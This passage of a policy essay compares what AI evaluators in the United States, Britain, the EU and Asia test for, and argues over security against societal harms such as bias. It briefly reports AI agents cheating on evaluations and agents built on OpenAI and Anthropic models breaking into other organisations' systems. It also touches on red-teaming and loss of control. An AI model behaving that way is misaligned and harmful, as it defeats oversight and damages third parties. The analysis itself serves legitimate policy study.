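In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Lutnick did not identify any of the institute's tests as censorship. The new centre's tasks were to:

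- help develop guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- look for security weaknesses, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
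- coordinate evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

Commentators disagreed about how much this changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. The centre's tasks support both readings. It would still test frontier models for national security dangers under voluntary agreements, but it would also promote American industry, and its duties did not include protecting the public from other harms.

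For its national security evaluations, the department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It did not define "demonstrable", which most naturally means that a test can show the risk now, rather than that somebody predicts it. Bias is left out because the evaluations concern national security. It would count as demonstrable, since a paired test shows bias more cleanly than most tests show a biological danger.

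"Demonstrable" matters more for loss of control, which the remit doesn't mention. An official who thought the danger speculative could cite that word to exclude loss of control, while another could include it because "such as" makes the list open-ended. The centre has shown some interest in the warning signs, with posts on its research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

CAISI's remit stayed the same after its latest change of name. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their official communications, as the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows. By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as in 2025, in nearly identical words,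 with "SI" for "AI" and a few references to another NIST unit removed.

CAISSI's recent work includes DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the centre. The answers, such as how to synthesise a protein, could serve good or bad purposes. Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

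According to Scale, existing benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are realistic and ambiguous, so it can show whether safeguards work when a user's purpose is unclear. The May 2026 agreements also allow tests in classified environments and let specialists from other agencies take part (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The centre has stopped publishing its research, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, which limits what outsiders can learn about this work.

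NIST still uses the word "bias" elsewhere. In May 2026 the agency dropped "Safety" from its AI consortium's name and reorganised the consortium into six task groups, one of them called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. But this group works with an intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and system vulnerabilities. Its purpose is to help intelligence analysts use language models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Analysts need to know whether a model distorts a report, which has little to do with whether an employer's model treats job applicants fairly.

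Another task group, on AI risks and impacts, might come closer to societal harm, since it supports a general toolkit for assessing those risks and impacts. It is hard to know what the group will do because NIST has not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes.

### Executive Order 14409

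On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second layer of testing and put intelligence and security agencies at its centre. Much of the order concerns the defence of computer networks, including a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. The part about frontier models sets up a process with several steps:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold.
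2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models cross it. These are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for instance, can strengthen their defences early.

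The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may get the model even later. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have asked for 90 days.

Every step from the third onwards is voluntary for the developer, and the White House gave agencies no new power to require a licence. However, the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and it suggests that Congress consider such measures alongside the order.

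NIST has only a consultative role in this part of the order. CAISSI's remit covers unclassified evaluations, so others run the classified cyber tests and decide what the results mean. The threshold for a covered frontier model depends only on cyber capability. A model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen, or was unusually good at changing voters' minds, would not be covered if it was poor at hacking. However, a model that is very strong in one field is often strong in others. CAISSI can also still test for biological dangers under its own agreements, but no similar agreement covers persuasion.

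The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers could decline to take part, that officials could define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days might not be long enough to find problems. The order provides no new money and does not make clear what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as building the tests.

### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a framework, and a White House official said that they met the deadline. The tests and thresholds are secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the framework is unclassified but that the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but on the day officials were due to brief companies, people familiar with the plans told Semafor that the leading firms had yet to see the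 details (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. Its later article, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, described it as a framework for evaluating cybersecurity risks and cited a Politico report that it would apply only to the top models from American developers. If so, the framework would not cover lower-tier or foreign models, though CAISSI could still assess them.

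CBS News reported in September that the government doesn't have to release its findings and that neither side has to disclose whether a company took part. OpenAI disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review "productive". By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, according to Hale (2026), *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

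There are reasons for some of this secrecy. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass, and a detailed test of hacking skill could help an attacker. Neither reason explains why the government would withhold the list of subjects it tests. AISI also withholds some of its methods, but it describes many others and publishes its risk domains, so anyone can see that the list includes cyberattacks but not discrimination. Nobody outside the American process can check whether the framework covers anything beyond cybersecurity.

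### The two remits compared

The table shows what each evaluator covers, according to its published remit and plans. The American column includes the NSA's role under the executive order.

| Harm | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes: automated tests and expert probing | Yes, with separate classified tests under the order |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, with details kept secret | Yes |
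| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | Yes, with a dedicated team | Not named |
| Loss of control | Yes: several teams | Not named, but the list of risks is open-ended |
| Backdoors and other hidden behaviour | Yes, within work on safeguards and control | Yes, in adversaries' systems |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes, including commercial and political influence | Only malign foreign influence through adversaries' systems |
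| Emotional dependence | Yes: a priority | No |
| Overreliance on AI in critical systems | Yes: a priority | No |
| Financial instability | Yes: a priority | No |
| Labour-market disruption | Monitoring, as a threat to economic stability | No |
| Mass AI-generated content | Monitoring | No |
| Bias and discrimination | No, since February 2025 | No |
| Unequal outcomes between groups | Not named | Not named |

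Of the two, only CAISI comes close to a security-only remit, and its remit is narrower than most defenders of that approach would want because it doesn't mention loss of control. AISI's remit is nominally security, but some of its work is on societal harms. It has kept up both kinds of work, which weakens the claim that a technical evaluator will lose its focus on weapons and cyberattacks if it takes on societal questions. AISI's example is weaker evidence that such a body can test for societal harms before a model's release, because its resilience team mostly studies what happens afterwards.

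The American remit also makes a model's origin matter more than its effects. Suppose a Chinese chatbot leans slightly towards one party when American voters ask it about an election. CAISI could investigate this as malign foreign influence. If an American chatbot leaned the same way and moved as many votes, nothing in CAISI's remit would direct it to investigate. AISI could study both chatbots, as long as it treated the lean as influence rather than bias.

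## Remits that include risks to rights and society

Peter Kyle took bias off AISI's agenda by letter. No single official could do that in the European Union, because the risks are set out in legislation. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks, including those to fundamental rights and society. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. The Act may not lead anyone to test a frontier model for discrimination, however, because a voluntary code fills in the details and leaves much of that decision to developers.

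### The AI Act's definition of systemic risk

The Act calls these dangers "systemic risks". Its definition, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reprints, has three parts ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI):

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced general-purpose models.
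- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

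The second part of the definition is very broad, but the first part narrows it considerably. Suppose a frontier model scores a CV five points lower when the name on it sounds foreign, and a much weaker model from two years earlier does the same. The bias may affect millions of applicants and break equality law. But because the weaker model is just as biased, the risk doesn't look specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a developer can argue that it isn't systemic. If the scoring gap grew as models improved, the case for calling the bias systemic would be much stronger.

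### The Code's short list and its long one

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta didn't sign, though the Act still binds it.

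Every signatory to the safety chapter must treat four risks as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more destructive;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks;
- harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or powerful decision-makers.

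The Code sets demanding testing rules for these four. Evaluators need suitable access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Developers must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified.

For the long list, signatories must identify possible risks themselves under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. It also lists "discriminatory bias" as a model tendency that could create a systemic risk. Signatories then keep only the risks that meet the legal definition of systemic risk.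 So a signatory must consider discrimination, but can stop there if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

All four compulsory risks are close to the security dangers that the British and American evaluators test for. Even manipulation, the closest of the four to a societal harm, covers only influence that someone or something exerts strategically. A chatbot that favoured one political party because its training data did would probably fall outside that wording, even if it changed many votes.

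The Code covers discrimination more firmly after a model's release. If a signatory learns that its model was involved in a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, it has 15 days to report the incident to the AI Office, compared with two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But biased decisions are rarely obvious. A rejected applicant doesn't see the score that the same CV would have received under another name, so requiring signatories to report breaches is a poor substitute for requiring them to test for bias.

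### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Discrimination began on the compulsory list and came off it halfway through the drafting.

| Version of the Code | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks |
| Second draft | One of five risks that every signatory must assess |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | An example to consider when drawing up the long list |

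The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice listed large-scale discrimination alongside weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and automated AI research, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described the risk more fully, as illegal discrimination caused by a model's own tendencies, for instance when many organisations use the model for high-stakes automated decisions. This closely matches the benefits agency's case. A note excluded intentional misuse, so this was the only compulsory risk that could not involve an attacker.

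The second draft also explained how the drafters chose risks. Among other things, they asked whether a developer could meaningfully assess the risk and whether anyone had shown that at least some aspects of it could be measured. They included discrimination under those criteria, so at that stage they evidently didn't think it was impossible to test for.

The drafters were independent experts selected by the AI Office, including Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Anka Reuel, a vice-chair of the group on governance, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). After receiving 336 submissions on the second draft, they moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to an optional list in the third. They acknowledged that these risks were serious but considered them "better addressed through other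 parts of the AI Act or other laws", including those on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argued against this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Its case rests partly on the Act itself. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models, and the Act recognises that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT argued that a model used as the foundation for thousands of products can amplify an existing problem to a new scale, even if weaker models have the same problem.

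I think the drafters have the better of this argument, narrowly. 

The definition first requires that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A recital can guide how a court reads that requirement but can't remove it. Reach helps show that an impact is significant, which is a separate condition.

CDT also answered the drafters on their own terms, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern holds for current models, this form of bias grows with capability. One finding about one dialect can't establish that discrimination in general does, but it exposes a problem with the Code. A developer can't know whether a bias is specific to its most capable model without testing that model against weaker ones, and the Code lets it decide the question before running those tests.

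The drafters' claim about other laws is weaker. CDT went through them one at a time:

- The AI Act's main protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and a product can contain a frontier model without falling into a regulated category.
- The maker of a regulated product has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or through technical information. It may be unable to fix a bias in a model that it bought from somebody else.
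- The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights before using a system covers public authorities and only some private bodies.
- The Digital Services Act requires such assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A later delay has strengthened this objection. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027. These rules, which cover uses such as recruitment and public benefits, are the drafters' main alternative, and they will not apply until more than two years after the final Code appeared. Benefits claimants would still have ordinary equality and data protection law, but those laws mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong.

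The platform law has had more effect. In January 2026 the Commission used it to investigate X over manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool. The drafters were right that another law can sometimes cover a societal harm, but the platform law applied here only because Grok was part of a very large platform.

Other civil society groups joined the protest in a letter that CDT (2025) published. The letter cited a news report that EU legislators had raised "great concern" about the Code. The Code's final version dropped the optional list and told signatories to draw on examples such as non-discrimination. This changed the wording more than the substance, because the Code kept the test of specificity. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs stood by their reading and urged the Commission to say clearly that the obligations apply only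 to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They expected the rules to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office has powers over these companies that AISI lacks, and they took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

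The rules on access are especially strong. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for a model's weights, its source code and any level of access the developer's own employees have. They can make the developer switch off logging so that it can't watch the tests. They can appoint outside experts after checking for financial and contractual ties to developers. In urgent cases where there is initial evidence of a breach, they can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

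These powers follow the Act's definition of systemic risk, not the Code's short list, so the AI Office could examine a model for discrimination even if its developer had decided that no such test was necessary. But to order changes on the ground of systemic risk, the Office would have to show that the bias met the definition, including the difficult first part. The Commission seems willing to read the law broadly. In a statement when enforcement began, it listed "threats to fundamental rights" as a systemic risk alongside the Code's four, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

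Staffing is a more immediate limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and AP reported days later that the AI Office was adding 38. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the safety unit alone, and cited AISI's fast, well-paid recruitment as the example to follow. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

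The Commission had little practical experience with the newest models before August. In May 2026 it still depended on companies to offer access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times but had not received access to Claude Mythos, which AISI had already tested.

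### What it has done since August

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers when the dialogues aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

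Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other, sent to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, covered how they complied with copyright rules. As described, neither set singled out discrimination or any other effect on society. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duty to assess such risks, so their replies may show whether any of them tested for bias.

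Recent incidents help explain these priorities. In July, an agent running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to get their models under control and mentioned a possible recall. A small team facing cases like these will naturally deal with security first, whatever its legal remit.

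In 2025 the office also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, divided into six lots. Four matched the Code's compulsory risks, the fifth covered "sociotechnical risks" and the last was for software to run tests of AI agents. The fifth lot could bring discrimination into the office's own work, even though it is not one of the Code's compulsory risks. But that contract is for developing methods, and there is no public sign yet that the AI Office has tested a frontier model for discrimination.

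Work on manipulation is also at an early stage. A taskforce of the Code's signatories has discussed how companies should identify harmful manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Developers must choose these scenarios before they can decide what to test.

### Singapore's search for cultural bias

Singapore has much weaker powers over developers, but it has run the kind of test that the European rules leave optional. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, organised a red-teaming exercise on cultural bias. Participants tried to get models to produce stereotypes, whereas most red-teaming tries to extract dangerous information, such as the anthrax recipe that AISI's staff obtained.

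The organisers wanted to address a gap in bias testing. Developers test mostly in English and for North American or western European stereotypes. A model that has learned to avoid those may still repeat prejudices about a region of Indonesia or an ethnic group in Vietnam, and a tester in California might not recognise them.

The exercise covered nine countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. In the first stage, 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies met in Singapore. More than 300 others took part online. They tested four models: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which a Singaporean national programme built for South-East Asian languages. Participants wrote prompts in English and in their own languages, and reviewers judged whether the answers really showed bias.

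The organisers' evaluation report, from February 2025, broke down the successful attempts:

| Feature of the successful attempts | Share |
|---|---|
| Prompt in a regional language | 69% |
| Prompt in English | 31% |
| Bias appeared after a single prompt | 86% |
| Gender bias | 26% |
| Bias about race, religion or ethnicity | 23% |
| Bias about geography or national identity | 23% |
| Socio-economic bias | 19% |

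The single-prompt figure is the most useful for the argument about remits because it suggests that users could encounter these stereotypes without any elaborate attack. Tests limited to determined adversaries would therefore focus on the wrong people.

The language figures need more care. They are shares of successes, not rates of success. If participants made 69% of their attempts in regional languages, the models would have been equally biased in both. A fair comparison would divide the successes in each language by the attempts in that language:

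success rate = biased answers found ÷ attempts made

Even that rate would come from people who were looking for bias, so it wouldn't show how often ordinary users encounter it. The exercise was good at discovering kinds of bias that standard tests miss, but less suited to ranking models or estimating harm. It didn't follow anyone to see whether a biased answer made them lose a job or a loan.

### Japan and India

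Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Its guide to evaluating AI safety, published that September, lists ten things an evaluation should check. "Fairness and inclusion" is one, along with toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, privacy, security, robustness and explainability. The guide is mainly for companies that develop or provide AI systems, and it doesn't commit the institute to testing each frontier model for all ten.

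India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub connected to universities and other partners. Much of the associated work is funded through grants for tools, including ones to reduce bias in healthcare, assess fairness and audit algorithms. This suits a country where caste, religion and dozens of major languages create forms of discrimination that foreign benchmarks rarely cover. The work is still closer to developing tests than to examining the newest models.

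Broad remits have produced many more lists and tools than published tests of frontier models. Singapore ran its exercise through an agency that chose the subject, paid for the work and published the results. The agency didn't need a right to compel developers, because people can look for stereotypes through an ordinary chat window. The AI Office has strong rights of access but has apparently not yet used them for this purpose, so a lack of legal power doesn't explain the shortage of published tests.

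### What evaluators test together

Britain, the United States, the EU, Singapore, Japan and several other governments formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. India wasn't a founding member. In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Its first three joint exercises focused on making tests comparable between countries. The first, in late 2024, used a Llama model to compare results on academic knowledge, made-up answers and multilingual ability. The second tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu, with prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, and with prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and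 cybersecurity risks.

None of the three was about discrimination, and none looked at elections, jobs or emotional dependence. The second came closest to a societal question. It found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, so a Telugu speaker may get less protection from the same model than an English speaker. Solaiman and colleagues list such disparate performance as a form of bias, but the network measured it as a safety issue. Members could agree to check whether a safeguard works equally well in every language even if they would never agree on a joint test of fairness.

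## Which harms have the strongest claim on a state evaluator

No evaluator can test for everything, so a dispute about remits is partly a dispute about priorities. The AI Security Institute has published the factors it weighs when it chooses what to study. It favours:

- risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security;
- risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse;
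- solutions that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver.

These criteria supply most of the case for a security-only remit, which runs as follows:

1. An evaluator has too few staff, and too little time with unreleased models, to test for every harm.
2. It should therefore concentrate on harms that are severe, that frontier models make worse and that a state is best able to test for.
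3. Misuse and loss of control meet all three conditions.
4. Most societal harms fail at least one of them.
5. So the evaluator should test for misuse and loss of control, and leave societal harms to others.

Ranking security harms above societal ones supports funding security evaluations first, but it doesn't establish that a state evaluator should fund nothing else. AISI already has more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, and one more may teach it less than a first test of something it has never examined, even if cyberattacks are the worse danger. Anyone defending a security-only remit also has to argue that societal work would damage the security work, or that somebody else will do the societal work.

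### Who takes which side

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, argued that no single agency can attend to every effect of AI, and that grouping bioweapons with the ethnic diversity of AI-generated images exposes both to "toxic political discourse". He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who both wanted more precise language. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for the effort to prevent extinction and the effort to make banks' loans fair. Their complaint was about the term "AI safety", so someone could accept it and still give both jobs to one institution.

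Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a newsletter essay from early 2025, argues that there would be little point in having a government that didn't assess dangers such as biological attacks and large-scale cyberattacks. It says the Biden administration defined AI safety so broadly that nobody could put the definition into practice, and that this breadth made the whole subject partisan. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) also called for a permanent agency focused on realistic risks to national security and public safety.

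These defenders disagree about what a narrow remit should contain. The Hyperdimensional essay is mostly about malicious users. Brookings dismisses the fear of out-of-control AI as a fantasy that distracts policymakers, while Yudkowsky considers loss of control the main reason to worry. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. This fell short of loss of control, but it makes the fear much harder to dismiss as fantasy.

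In March 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024) asked NIST to keep its view of AI safety broad enough to cover "the entire range of algorithmic harms". The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and Mozilla, according to Data & Society, which also signed. They argued that work on speculative dangers shouldn't compromise NIST's scientific integrity, and that the best preparation for new risks was to develop evidence-based methods to identify, measure and reduce harm.

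The US AI Safety Institute heard much the same from academics and civil society groups that September, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). The 15 organisations listed as participants ranged from RAND and Stanford to the National Fair Housing Alliance. Participants agreed that security risks could have far-reaching effects, but they also wanted the Safety Institute to cover harm from current uses of AI.

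When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that ministers had explicitly cut bias out of its scope. He warned that inaction could turn the public against AI, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said the change downgraded ethics. He was especially concerned about transparency, warning that if the government took no interest in the data used to train models, the biggest internet platforms would make decisions about it in private.

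The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had a different complaint. It saw AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence, and argued that this threatened national security because the models themselves have cyber vulnerabilities. So even people who care mainly about security can object to how an evaluator pursues it.

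According to UKAuthority, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that the institute had focused on security from the start. A government spokesperson told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had never been priorities. Both replies, like Peter Kyle's statement to Parliament, leave out the institute's early work on bias.

The think tank ITIF took neither side in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), arguing that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI because this would do more for progress than further work on narrow risks.

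### How scarce staff and access are

The first premise is true, since AISI has to choose which models to test and the American framework allows at most 30 days of early access.

But not all tests need to happen during early access. Before the model is released, testers need to check whether it will provide a weapons recipe, because nobody can withdraw the recipe once it is out. A paired CV test can wait until the week after release, so it needn't take early access time from the chemists. The two kinds of work do compete for money and for the attention of managers and ministers, but that is a weaker reason to exclude one of them.

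Albergotti supports his view by comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination at work, retrain people who lose their jobs, check that products are safe and cut carbon emissions. It would probably do all of these badly. But the comparison works because the United States has another agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, to deal with workplace discrimination. When Britain announced AISI's new focus, the government had not answered a question from Fortune (2025) about who might monitor bias instead. The programmes that Kyle later named don't appear to fill the gap.

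A reader who commented on the Hyperdimensional essay offered a better version of the argument. The reader wrote that focused organisations are more likely to succeed, so existing regulators should usually pay for evaluations in their own fields, except in industries critical to national security. On this view, a government that narrows one body's remit should also fund others to do the rest.

### Catastrophe against harm that is already happening

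Expert opinion only partly supports the claim about severity that defenders of a narrow remit rely on most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous ratings and reasons. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

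If governments and companies carried on as before, the experts put the chance at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. They gave 18% for the centralisation of power and about 13% for false information, which the researchers defined as information that AI systems spread inadvertently. Saeri and colleagues also asked about a future in which governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions:

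| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with precautions | Within a security-only remit? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | Yes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Yes |
| Environmental harm | 12% | No |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | No |
| Centralisation of power | 11% | Only if someone misuses AI to seize it |
| AI misalignment | 9% | Yes, as a cause of loss of control |
| Competition between developers or states | 7% | No |

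On these figures, severity doesn't distinguish security dangers from societal harms. The experts thought inequality and unemployment were about as likely to end in catastrophe as weapons, and slightly more likely than misaligned AI. Discrimination was also among the 24 risks, but it was not among the five they rated most severe or the five that stayed above 10% with precautions.

The small differences in the table mean little. For weapons and cyberattacks without precautions, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 15% to 27.5%. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the groups that rated unemployment and weapons may have differed.

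The definition of catastrophe may matter even more. American regulators value a life at very roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold in the survey. A bad recession could therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds might not be equivalent. With a stricter definition, weapons would probably rank above unemployment.

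Irreversibility is a better argument for putting security first. An employer that discovers a biased hiring model can replace it, and a court can compensate the applicants. If a novice uses a model to make a pathogen that spreads, finding the fault in the model afterwards won't undo the deaths. Evaluators can learn about reversible harms from early cases after release, but they have to test for irreversible ones in advance. This is a strong reason to use scarce pre-release access to test for weapons and escape risks, but it doesn't justify ignoring reversible harms. Some societal harms may also be hard to reverse, because people who have slowly lost their economic and political influence might no longer have the means to win it back.

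Critics of a narrow remit stress certainty instead. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, whereas nobody has yet used a chatbot to start a pandemic. The Hyperdimensional essay concedes that bioterrorism is surprisingly rare. One way to compare the two kinds of harm is to ask how much damage a test can be expected to prevent:

expected benefit = probability of the harm × its size × share of it that testing would prevent

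A 1% chance of harming 10 million people has the same expected size as a certainty of harming 100,000. So an evaluator can have good reason to prioritise an unlikely catastrophe and also to test for bias that harms fewer people. The last term in the formula gets less attention than it should. AISI can't stop a release, so its tests prevent harm only if a developer, a minister or the public acts on them. Developers have usually been willing to fix the weapons-related weaknesses that AISI reports, but it is less clear what they would do about a finding of bias.

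Some participants in the 2024 listening session also suggested that present harms, such as biased language models or AI failures in a water supply, could create greater risks over time if nobody dealt with them. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis follows the same reasoning. This reasoning is plausible for infrastructure failures, where faults can spread from one system to another, but nobody has shown that bias in today's models grows into a catastrophe.

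### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often claim that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disputes this view.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

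In the first study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

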